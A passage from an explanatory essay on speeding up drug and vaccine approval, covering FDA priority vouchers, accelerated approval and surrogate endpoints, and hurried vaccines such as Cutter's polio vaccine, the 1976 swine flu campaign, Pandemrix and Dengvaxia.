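### Shelved, or still running?

Makary left the FDA in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. On 12 November Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. The report drew on six sources and internal documents, according to pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026). One source said the agency still accepted applications but did not move them forward. But a health department spokesperson said the programme was "ongoing" and that the FDA was studying comments from a public hearing in June.

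By then the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, five of them after Makary left, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). Several reached patients at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have, though not all the credit belongs to the voucher. One of the latest, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, took about as long as the FDA usually needs for a breakthrough cancer treatment, and the voucher panel did not vet it.

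Twelve drugs are too few to show whether the reviews were worse. If 5% of drugs have a severe safety problem after a normal review and 15% after a rushed one, as in Carpenter's corrected figures, there would be a 14% chance that no problem ever appeared even if all 12 reviews were rushed. If none of the reviews was worse than normal, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one problem.

### What a shorter review can save

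Saving eight months takes less than a tenth off the decade or so a drug needs to reach the market. But those eight months may help patients more than eight months saved earlier. Most drugs fail during trials, while the FDA approves about 60% of those that reach an application, so a month saved during review is more likely to bring patients a working drug sooner.

How much patients gain from faster approval depends on what they can take in the meantime. People who wanted Lilly's obesity pill could already get other effective drugs, although some would have preferred a pill to an injection.

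For some of the time before a decision, nobody is running trials or reviewing data. Kate Rawson, a policy analyst quoted by Eglovitch, said that the voucher programme removed the "administrative dead space" between the end of a trial and the company's application. The FDA has used a similar method for cancer drugs since 2018. Companies send trial data as they become available, and reviewers start work before the application is complete.

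A one-month review may be quite thorough if FDA staff have already been studying the drug for half a year, but it is much less reassuring if they first see the data when the review begins. It is hard to judge a review's thoroughness from its official length unless the FDA also says how much work its staff did beforehand.

Reviewers can also finish sooner if there are more of them, as there were after 1992. But the voucher programme expanded after the drug centre had lost a fifth of its staff in a year. Unless the remaining reviewers had time to spare, they could decide faster on one company's drug only by reading less carefully or by making another company wait longer.

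## What happens when the confirming trial is left until after approval?

Since 1992, the United States has used accelerated approval to let companies sell drugs before anyone has shown that they help patients. This saves about three years, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), while reading an application faster saves a few months. Accelerated approval has given patients some excellent drugs early, but patients have also spent years taking drugs that turned out to do nothing for them.

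### A quick measurement in place of a slow one

Surrogate endpoints save time, but Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) explain in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that a surrogate has to predict how the outcome will change when a treatment changes the surrogate. An association with the disease is not enough. Smokers with yellow fingers get more lung cancer, for example, but cleaning off the stain doesn't lower their risk.

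The FDA accepts some well-studied surrogates, such as "bad" cholesterol, for regular approval. (As torcetrapib showed, even these can mislead.) Accelerated approval is for surrogates with a weaker record, and works like this:

1. The company shows that its drug improves the surrogate, often in a small trial with no control group.
2. The FDA decides whether the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit in a serious disease.
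3. The company starts selling the drug and agrees on dates for a confirmatory trial.
4. If that trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails or never happens, the FDA asks the company to withdraw the drug, and can force it to.

Each approval covers a particular use, such as one type of cancer, so a drug can lose one use and keep the others.

### What AIDS patients asked for

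Accelerated approval began with demands from people who were dying. In October 1988, when only one drug was approved against HIV, more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental ones. Many of them expected to die before the usual trials could finish. For them, a drug that might not work was better than none, and they thought the risk was theirs to take. It is hard to find a stronger case for urgency, because the deadline was real and the people who would suffer from a mistake were the ones asking for the drugs.

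The FDA issued its accelerated approval rule in 1992. For HIV drugs, the agency relied at first on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, and later on viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. Both measures are closely linked to the cause of death, since patients die of infections that their depleted immune systems can't fight.

In the Concorde trial, people without symptoms who took the drug AZT early had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but did not live longer. Viral load proved a much better guide. Doctors began combining several drugs in 1996, which pushed the virus down to very low levels, and between 1995 and 1997 American AIDS deaths fell by more than half. Even a year's delay in approving those drugs could have led to thousands more deaths.

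The programme's early record was good. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, count 52 accelerated approvals in the programme's first decade, about two-thirds of them for infectious diseases. The FDA later converted 44 to regular approval, and companies lost or gave up six. All four researchers worked for the drug company Amgen, but they took their counts from FDA records.

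### The drugs that fixed the heartbeat and killed the patient

People often have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors in the 1980s had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed obvious that these would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

Researchers at 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. They first gave each patient the drugs openly to find out who responded. Only patients whose extra heartbeats were suppressed entered the main trial and were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone who entered the main trial.

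In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients taking one of these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, NEJM Journal Watch reports. That is about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 people treated. Disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that too in August 1991. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a report on both stages, describes excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

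Encainide and flecainide were already on sale when CAST began. They were approved before the 1992 rule, so CAST is not evidence against accelerated approval itself, but it shows how badly a sensible surrogate can fail. A doctor watching a heart monitor would have seen the treatment succeed. If a patient then died, the doctor would have had little reason to suspect the drug, because people who have had heart attacks often die suddenly anyway. Detecting the harm required a control group and took 22 months with fewer than 1,500 patients.

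Approving only drugs with a large effect on the surrogate would not have prevented the mistake here, since the effect on extra beats was large. The companies, insurers and experts whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed did think that a large effect made later success more likely. But surrogates predict benefits and usually reveal little about a drug's other effects on the body. Avastin had a similar problem when used for breast cancer. It delayed tumour growth, but patients did not live longer, partly because more of them died from the treatment.

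### How often does confirmation come?

Most accelerated approvals are now for cancer drugs. Their usual surrogates are response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink) and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows again or the patient dies).

The best-known count is Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff's *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (*JAMA*, 2024). It covers 46 cancer uses to which the FDA gave accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, so every company had had at least five years to finish its trial. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), only 43% had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval.

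Later counts cover more drugs. Tibau and colleagues followed every cancer use that received accelerated approval up to 2022. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (Ronnebaum, 2026) covered most diseases up to the end of 2025. *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* also covered most diseases up to the end of 2025, but included more approvals. It comes from Friends of Cancer Research, a group that campaigns for faster access to cancer drugs.

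| Count | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46, cancer | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, cancer | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Ronnebaum | 291, most diseases | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344, all diseases | 54% | 13% | 32% |

The FDA converts somewhat more than half of accelerated approvals to regular approval, and companies withdraw about one in six. Conversion often doesn't mean that a drug has been shown to extend life. Of the conversions in the *JAMA* study, 40% relied on survival, 44% on progression-free survival and most of the rest on tumour shrinkage, so the FDA often confirmed one surrogate with another. One drug received regular approval after its confirmatory trial had failed. Tibau and colleagues found a survival gain in only 34 of 102 trials behind conversions.

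A trial can also miss a real benefit. Patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which makes the two groups' survival more alike. Some researchers never measured quality of life, so nobody knows whether it improved. The 43% includes only drugs with a demonstrated benefit, so the share that help patients could be higher.

Among the drugs that Tibau and colleagues studied, the median time to conversion was 3.1 years and the median time to withdrawal was 3.8. Withdrawals have probably become faster, but by less than the figures from Beakes-Read and colleagues suggest. Their median was 10.4 years for approvals in the programme's first decade and 3.5 for those granted between 2012 and 2021. They stopped counting at the end of 2021, so they could not have recorded a ten-year wait for any drug in the later group.

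Delays are common. HCPLive reports on a study of 100 follow-up trials that companies had completed or should have completed, of which 54 were late. Beakes-Read and colleagues found delays less common, counting 22 of the 30 longest-pending approvals as "on time", but 12 of those 22 were on time only because the FDA had agreed to revise the dates. Some of the reasons were good, such as the pandemic, but patients still had to wait longer for the results.

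### Did patients gain on balance?

A programme that lets some useless drugs through can still do more good than harm, as the earlier drug example showed. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this balance for Medicare, the US insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They estimated that 178,708 patients took a cancer drug for one of 90 uses while it was available only through accelerated approval, and that these patients had gained 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of about five months each.

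The gains in survival were very uneven. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, provided 68% of the total. Of the 90 uses, 41 did not extend life and four appeared to shorten it. About 17% of patients took a drug for a use that companies later withdrew, and by 2020 that share had risen to a quarter. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

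Naci and colleagues' estimate may be too low because they assumed that a drug with no survival data added no life. It may also be too high because, when they could not tell which use a patient had taken a drug for, they chose the one with a proven survival benefit. Still, the total is large enough that abolishing accelerated approval for cancer drugs would probably have caused many deaths. It would be better to keep the early access and find out sooner which drugs work. For breast cancer, drugs without a survival benefit spent 36 months on average under accelerated approval, while those with one spent 16. More patients therefore got early access to the drugs that didn't extend life.

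### Why the trial is harder to run once the drug is on sale

Before approval, joining a trial is often the only way for a patient to get a new drug. Afterwards a doctor can prescribe it, and few patients will accept a one-in-two chance of a placebo. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that enrolment typically falls once a drug is on sale. In an extreme example from outside accelerated approval, the FDA approved Tavneos in 2021 for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, on condition that its maker run a further safety study. By the autumn of 2025 the company had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients, according to Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*. At that pace, enrolment would take more than half a century. Liver damage was one of the harms the study was meant to measure, and the FDA meanwhile identified dozens of cases possibly or probably linked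 to the drug.

The company also has less reason to hurry once the drug is approved. Delay no longer costs it sales, and the trial's result could take away the sales it already has. A company that expects a good result may still move quickly, because success brings rewards such as better insurance coverage. That may be why drugs with a proven survival benefit took 2.2 years to reach regular approval in the study by Tibau and colleagues, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. An AI developer that promises to add a safeguard after releasing a model has a similar incentive to take its time.

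Companies can keep selling a drug for years without confirming that it helps patients. In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Exondys 51, Sarepta's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease in which patients lack the protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level to be likely to help, and Exondys 51 produced less than 1%. Sarepta missed the deadline for confirming a benefit and still sells the drug. In November 2025, it published trials of two similar products, in which treated patients were no better at climbing stairs after 96 weeks than patients on placebo. Sarepta still plans to seek regular approval for both products.

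### Makena: twelve years on the market

The FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection, in 2011 for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In a small trial, fewer of the women who received it gave birth early. Early birth was the surrogate for the baby's health, which is what parents and doctors care about.

The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women, most of them outside the United States, because American women could already get the treatment. Its results came out in 2019, and Makena had neither reduced early births nor improved the babies' health. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020. Covis, which owned the drug by then, argued that it might still help women at the highest risk, and that most of the women in the new trial had been at lower risk than those in the original one. This was a fair point about the trial and a reason to test Makena in high-risk women,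 but it wasn't evidence that the drug worked for them.

In October 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14–1 to withdraw Makena (Medical Xpress, 2023). The agency removed it the following April, two and a half years after proposing to do so (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). This was the first time the FDA had formally forced an early-approved drug off the market (Fortune, 2023). The drug, whose possible side effects include blood clots and depression, had been on sale for 12 years, including about four after the trial's result.

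Only three companies have ever contested a withdrawal, and Ronnebaum found that companies complied with the FDA's request in 92% of cases. But a regulator may still hesitate to seek a withdrawal if it expects a long dispute.

### Aducanumab: the trial that nobody will finish

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an Alzheimer's drug that clears a protein called amyloid from the brain. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials that measured patients' memory and daily functioning, but stopped both in 2019 because they looked likely to fail. A later analysis found a benefit in one but not the other. The FDA's advisers voted against regular approval, and three of them resigned after the agency instead gave the drug accelerated approval in June 2021, using the reduction in amyloid as a surrogate.

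A surrogate is useful when nobody yet knows the outcome. With aducanumab, researchers had already measured the outcome twice and got conflicting answers, so another trial of memory and functioning would have been the natural next step. The FDA required one but gave Biogen until 2030 to report the results. Medicare restricted coverage to patients in approved studies, and the drug sold poorly. In 2024 Biogen discontinued it and ended the confirmatory trial early, so nobody knows whether it worked.

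Lecanemab, another amyloid drug, by contrast received accelerated approval in January 2023, after its maker had finished a trial of nearly 1,800 patients. The drug modestly slowed their decline, which lent some support to targeting amyloid, and the FDA converted the approval to a traditional one six months later. Patients learned promptly whether lecanemab worked because the trial did not depend on the drug's sales.

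### What the 2022 reform changed

The dispute over aducanumab helped persuade Congress to change the law in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It must set the trial's conditions by the time of approval, and companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. Congress also gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) points out that the FDA could already withdraw approval if a drug's maker failed to pursue the trial diligently. The agency had rarely used that power.

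In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA says that a trial generally counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, has begun enrolling patients and is making enough progress to finish on time. A company that meets these conditions has enrolled at least some patients before the drug goes on sale, so the reform in effect replaces a postponed trial with one that overlaps the first years of sales.

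Having the confirming trial under way before approval should help. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, the median time to regular approval was 2.8 years if the trial was already running at accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it was not. Part of that gap arises because a trial with a head start finishes sooner after approval even if it takes just as long. Companies with promising drugs may also start their trials earlier. Whatever the reason for the gap, patients benefit from the head start because fewer of them take the drug before the result is known.

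There is less evidence about the reform itself. Of the 11 new drugs and vaccines that received accelerated approval in 2023, ten had a confirmatory trial under way or complete, according to Citeline's *FDORA Effect?*. That may not be a change from earlier practice. Among the cancer drugs that Tibau and colleagues studied, 79% of those that reached regular approval had a trial running at the start. If that were still the rate, we would expect to see ten or more out of 11 about 29% of the time by chance alone.

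Withdrawals have become more common. The FDA withdrew approval for six cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, Kaltenboeck and colleagues report, though the increase began before the new law. The only contested withdrawal under the new procedure, of the blood cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months, compared with 11 for Avastin and 30 for Makena. One case is weak evidence, and drugs whose withdrawal is uncontested can still stay on sale for years. More than six years after approving Zepzelca for previously treated small cell lung cancer, the FDA withdrew that approval in September 2026 because a trial had failed to show longer survival (Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

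The new requirement is hardest on small companies with drugs for very rare diseases. Fewer than 150 Americans have Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which makes a drug for it, had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so it could not easily start the trial first. The FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2025 and let the company begin enrolling patients in early 2026. This exception seems reasonable, since a strict rule might have left these patients with no drug and no trial.

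Regulators can also avoid requiring a confirmatory trial by granting regular approval straight away. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025. The researchers worry that the FDA now uses accelerated approval too little, and they found that approvals based on tumour shrinkage and on trials without a control group were becoming more common. If the FDA gives such a drug regular approval, its maker does not have to run the confirmatory trial that the 2022 law was meant to speed up.

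## Which hurried vaccines did harm, and what would have caught it?

Unlike drugs with accelerated approval, vaccines mostly go to healthy people, many of them children, so even a small risk matters. Five vaccines since the 1950s did serious harm, but haste was not always the cause, and in two cases no trial of ordinary size would have revealed the danger.

### An RSV vaccine that made the disease worse

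Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) is a leading cause of hospital stays among young children. In the mid-1960s, American researchers tested a vaccine made from RSV killed with formaldehyde. They faced no deadline and gave other children a different vaccine for comparison. According to *Vaccine-Associated Enhanced Respiratory Disease*, children tolerated the RSV vaccine well and had an immune response to it. The vaccine would have looked like a success if the researchers had stopped there and used the immune response as a surrogate for protection.

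Then RSV spread through the places where the children lived. *Respiratory syncytial virus* gives the results of two trials. In one, 80% of the vaccinated children needed hospital treatment, against 5% of the control group. In the other, 69% developed pneumonia, against 9% of the controls. Two vaccinated toddlers died, aged 14 and 16 months.

A trial with a few dozen children is enough to show a difference that large, as long as it has a control group and lasts until the children are exposed to the virus. Without controls, doctors could have blamed the illness on a bad RSV season. If the trial had ended before the outbreak, researchers would have seen only that the vaccine raised antibodies and appeared safe.

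The RSV vaccine was still in trials, so it harmed only the volunteers. The harm made scientists extremely cautious about RSV vaccines, according to *Vaccine-enhanced disease*. Researchers kept samples of the failed vaccine and studied what had gone wrong, but regulators did not approve an RSV vaccine until 2023.

### Live virus in the polio vaccine

Polio paralysed children every summer. On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine had worked in a huge trial the year before. The US government licensed it within hours, according to *'Injections-While-You-Dance'*.

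There was good reason to hurry, because children needed the vaccine before the summer, and it did protect them. *The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955), published that November, reported early figures from New York State of 4.0 cases of paralytic polio per 100,000 vaccinated children and 20.9 per 100,000 unvaccinated children.

Manufacturers made the polio vaccine by treating live virus with formaldehyde until none of it could infect anyone. The manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's and the government's each tested every batch before the organisers used it in the 1954 trial. Four early batches failed, and the organisers delayed the trial by four weeks to check more vaccine.

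The government relaxed these checks in 1955. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), officials released most batches after reading the manufacturers' records. Before release, the government laboratory finished its own cell-culture tests on only about half of the batches and its monkey tests on six.

Cutter Laboratories in California was one of the manufacturers. About 400,000 people received its vaccine, some of which contained live virus. Langmuir and colleagues counted 204 resulting cases of polio, three-quarters of them paralytic, and 11 deaths. Only 79 of the cases were among people who had received the vaccine, while 105 were among their families and 20 among other contacts.

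The testing of batches failed. TIME's *Cutter Verdict* (1955) summarises the official investigation, which concluded that six of Cutter's 17 batches had contained live virus and found "fundamental weaknesses" in the government's own safety tests. A larger trial would not have prevented the harm, because the organisers of the 1954 trial used vaccine from only the two largest producers, and Cutter was not one of them.

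One weakness of the testing was its small samples. Suppose a batch contains one live virus particle in every 100 millilitres, so about one child in 100 receives a particle in a one-millilitre dose. Even if the test never misses a particle in the sample, a tester who examines 10 millilitres has a 90% chance of finding nothing. Examining 500 millilitres reduces that chance to below 1%.

Officials also required records only for the batches that manufacturers wanted to sell, so they did not see how many others had failed. When investigators looked at the full records, they found that tests had quite often detected live virus after the formaldehyde should have killed all of it. Officials could have asked for those records before licensing the vaccine, and the failures of 1954 gave them a reason to.

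Better batch tests might still have missed some contamination. Langmuir and colleagues strongly suspected that one batch from another company, Wyeth, had caused polio, but several laboratories tested it extensively and never found live virus.

Doctors noticed the Cutter cases quickly. The first report came from Chicago on 25 April, and five more came from California the next day. On 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its vaccine. On 7 May he recommended suspending all polio vaccination, and by 13 May officials were releasing batches under stricter rules.

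The hurried campaign may still have prevented more paralysis than it caused. Doctors had given more than four million injections by early May. If New York's figures held across the country, and each injection went to a different child, the vaccine spared nearly 700 children from paralysis that year, while Cutter's batches paralysed about 150 people. But the stricter rules came only a month after the licence. If officials had spent that month on better checks before releasing any vaccine, they would have kept most of the benefit and probably avoided most of the harm. Rushing did not get the vaccine to children sooner overall, because the suspension and the new tests held up supplies. The programme had planned to vaccinate 20 million children but had reached 6.5 million by the time of TIME's report.

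### A campaign against a pandemic that never came

In early 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza, and laboratories found that he and several others had a swine flu virus. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and few people under 50 had any protection against it.

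*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an inquiry for the US health secretary, describes how officials' estimates of the danger grew within a week. On 10 March, most members of the government's vaccine committee thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss the numbers. Three days later David Sencer, the director of the CDC, wrote a memo that called a pandemic "a strong possibility" and presented the decision as "go or no go". On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

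The pandemic never came. Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. *Simulation Study of the Effect of Influenza and Influenza Vaccination* reports that 10% to 20% of patients are permanently disabled and about 4% die within a year. According to *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979), the vaccine caused just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases in all.

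Officials ran the largest field trials that anyone had run for a flu vaccine, but they left out one useful test. Outside scientists suggested trying two doses in children. The campaign's plan was one dose per person, and the organisers never added the test. John Seal, one of the officials, said afterwards that it "would have been no trouble to bring back the volunteers". In June the organisers learned that a single dose of one type of vaccine gave many children sore arms or fevers, and that a single dose of the other did not protect them. A second set of trials took until November, by which time there was only enough suitable vaccine for one child in 12.

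The more important omission was a second decision, on whether to use the vaccine once it was made. Russell Alexander, a member of the vaccine committee, wanted officials to make the vaccine but consider storing it until there was more evidence that the virus was spreading. He asked at what point they would switch from vaccinating everyone to stockpiling, and nobody answered. In June Albert Sabin, who had developed another polio vaccine, also argued for waiting, with trained volunteers ready to vaccinate whole neighbourhoods if the virus reappeared.

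### Was it right to vaccinate before the virus spread?

Sencer and J. Donald Millar, who helped run the programme, defended it thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), writing that it is "better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction" when lives are at stake. They had feared that the virus would spread faster than anyone could vaccinate, because protection takes about two weeks to develop after the injection and the CDC expected most local campaigns to need two to three months. They also argue that the money involved was small beside the cost of a pandemic, and that if the virus had spread, the benefit of the vaccine would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

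A rough calculation supports the decision to vaccinate against swine flu in 1976, if the only alternative was to do nothing. A 2% chance of a pandemic that kills 50,000 Americans, a tenth of the 1918 toll, amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of dying from Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination at 1 in 2 million, so vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have caused about 100 deaths. A vaccine that prevented only a fifth of the pandemic deaths would have saved an expected 200 lives, about twice as many as it took.

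Officials could have made the vaccine and waited to use it. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their inquiry, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that only the decision to manufacture was urgent, because producers had to buy eggs to grow the virus. Sencer combined it with the decision to vaccinate everyone, which could have come later. Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred an agreed trigger for mass vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size. More generally, they wanted officials to state in advance what evidence would make them change course. Their report lists "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided" among the programme's seven main failings.

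Sencer and Millar's reply about speed is fair. Sceptical state officials told the inquiry that they could have vaccinated their populations within two months of a new outbreak, but nobody tested this claim. The actual programme vaccinated 6.4 million people in its busiest reported week, and at that rate it would have needed more than seven months to reach everyone. People would surely have come forward faster if their neighbours were falling ill, but perhaps not fast enough.

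The timing supports Neustadt and Fineberg's argument, however. Vaccination could not begin until October, so officials would have lost nothing by waiting until then to decide whether to begin vaccinating. By that time the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without swine flu, which was good evidence that the danger had fallen. Sencer and Millar themselves call the decision to begin vaccinating based on one outbreak "worthy of serious question and debate".

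### Narcolepsy after Pandemrix

A new swine flu virus did cause a pandemic in 2009. Early reports from Mexico suggested that it killed about 4 in every 1,000 people who caught it, which could have meant millions of deaths. The forecast of its spread was right, but the death rate was lower than people had feared, according to *History of narcolepsy at Stanford University*.

Regulators had prepared for such an emergency by approving a prototype of Pandemrix, a European vaccine, in 2008. The prototype used a bird flu strain, and in September 2009 they let the manufacturer substitute the new virus on the basis of limited trial data. More than 30 million people received the vaccine. In Finland and Sweden, vaccination ran from October to February, but the pandemic peaked in October and November, so some children were vaccinated after the peak.

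In August 2010 Finnish and Swedish doctors warned about narcolepsy, a chronic disorder that causes extreme daytime sleepiness and can cause sudden muscle weakness. The Finnish study *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence* found 9.0 new cases a year per 100,000 vaccinated children, compared with 0.7 per 100,000 unvaccinated children.

Estimates of the extra risk vary. *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines* gives a pooled figure of one case per 18,400 doses among children and adolescents, while an English study estimated about one per 53,000 doses (1.9 per 100,000). The flu virus itself may also trigger narcolepsy, since cases rose in China after the pandemic, apparently unrelated to vaccination. But *No Serological Evidence of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Virus Infection* found no sign in blood samples that infection had contributed to the Finnish cases.

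### What a trial of 20,000 people can miss

By the rule of three, if researchers vaccinate 20,000 people and see no case of a disease, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. A vaccine with that risk would harm 6,000 people in a campaign that reached 40 million.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in *N*, researchers must vaccinate about 3 × *N* people.

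| Harm | Extra risk | Expected cases among 20,000 | Chance of seeing none | People needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, 1976 | 1 in 105,000 | 0.2 | 83% | 315,000 |
| Narcolepsy in children, English estimate | 1 in 53,000 | 0.4 | 68% | 158,000 |
| Narcolepsy in children, pooled estimate | 1 in 18,400 | 1.1 | 34% | 55,000 |

The numbers in the last column are too low in practice. People also develop both diseases without any vaccine, so researchers would need several cases, rather than one, to show an excess.

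The rule also applies separately to each group of people, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 4,000 of the 20,000 volunteers are children, a trial with no cases leaves a possible risk to children of 1 in 1,300. The length of follow-up also matters, because a trial can't count cases that appear after it ends. Most of the children in Finland who developed narcolepsy after Pandemrix did so within about six months, so a trial that followed children for only six weeks would have missed many cases, however large it was.

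Haste therefore doesn't explain why researchers missed these two harms before release, or why they missed the rare clots and heart inflammation that doctors later linked to some COVID-19 vaccines.

Post-release monitoring found the harm in 1976 and again in 2010, but it protected more people the first time. Guillain-Barré syndrome usually appeared within five weeks of the injection, so officials could stop the programme while most Americans were still unvaccinated. The narcolepsy warning came six months after the main Finnish and Swedish campaigns ended. Finnish researchers could still measure the risk quickly, because health centres had recorded which children received the vaccine.

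### Dengvaxia and the children who had never had dengue

Dengue, a mosquito-borne disease, infects more than a million people a day, according to *Antibody-Dependent Enhancement*. Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine, was urgent because of this constant burden, not because of a deadline. From 2016, the Philippines gave it to about 830,000 children.

There are four types of dengue virus, and a second infection with a different type is often worse than the first. Antibodies left by the first infection can help the new virus enter cells instead of blocking it. In a child who has never had dengue, the vaccine can act like a first infection without symptoms, so the child's first real infection behaves like a dangerous second one. The vaccine strongly protects children who have already had dengue.

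The manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, had run trials with about 35,000 children. After two years, the vaccine had prevented 65.6% of dengue cases among children aged 9 to 16. But in the third year, vaccinated children aged two to five were over seven times as likely to be hospitalized with dengue as unvaccinated ones. Regulators treated this mainly as a problem of age and approved the vaccine for people aged nine and over. But young children are also less likely to have had dengue before, so comparing age groups could not show whether the risk came from being young or from never having been infected.

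Blood samples taken before vaccination could have shown which children had already had dengue, but researchers had not collected them from most of the children. *The Impact of the Newly Licensed Dengue Vaccine in Endemic Countries* warned that nobody knew whether the vaccinated children in hospital had been infected before. Nearly all the children without previous dengue produced antibodies after vaccination, so, as with the RSV vaccine, an antibody test alone would have been reassuring.

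Later analyses sorted the children by past infection. *Dengue Vaccine* (2021), the advice of a US government committee, reports that among never-infected children aged 9 to 16, the relative risk of a hospital stay was 0.77 in the first two years after vaccination and 2.64 in the third year. A two-year trial would have suggested that the vaccine slightly protected these children.

Even these results were not statistically significant. Over five years, about 1% of never-infected children in the placebo group went to hospital with dengue, and the vaccine raised that risk by roughly two-fifths. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5%, researchers would need nearly 8,000 never-infected children in each group. So taking blood from everyone and waiting another year or two might not have proved the harm in older children, but it would probably have given regulators enough warning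 to restrict the vaccine, especially alongside the results in younger children.

Most vaccinated children still benefited. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* assumes that about 125,000 of the vaccinated Philippine children had never had dengue. It estimates that over five years the vaccine prevented about 18 hospital stays for each one it caused, and 10 severe cases for each one it caused. Although these ratios are good for the country as a whole, they are a poor reason to vaccinate a child who has never had dengue.

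Doctors can avoid much of this conflict by testing children for past dengue infection before vaccinating them. In 2018 health authorities began recommending the vaccine only for people with evidence of past infection, and in 2019 the FDA approved it on similar terms. The test needs high specificity, because a false positive leads a doctor to vaccinate a child who has never had dengue. If 150 of every 1,000 children have never had dengue, vaccinating everyone puts all 150 at risk. A test with 95% specificity reduces that to about eight.

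## How were COVID-19 and Ebola vaccines tested so fast?

Developing a vaccine often takes more than ten years. Four to seven of those years are spent finding a target in the germ and testing it in cells and animals, according to *Preparing for COVID-19 exit strategies*. For COVID-19, Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine eleven months later, on 11 December. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* reports that at least ten vaccines had some form of authorisation by the end of that year.

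### Where the years went

Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January. They injected the first volunteer 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. They could move quickly because research on SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, had already pointed to the spike protein as the part of the virus to target. Scientists had done that research before the pandemic began, so nobody had to skip or shorten it.

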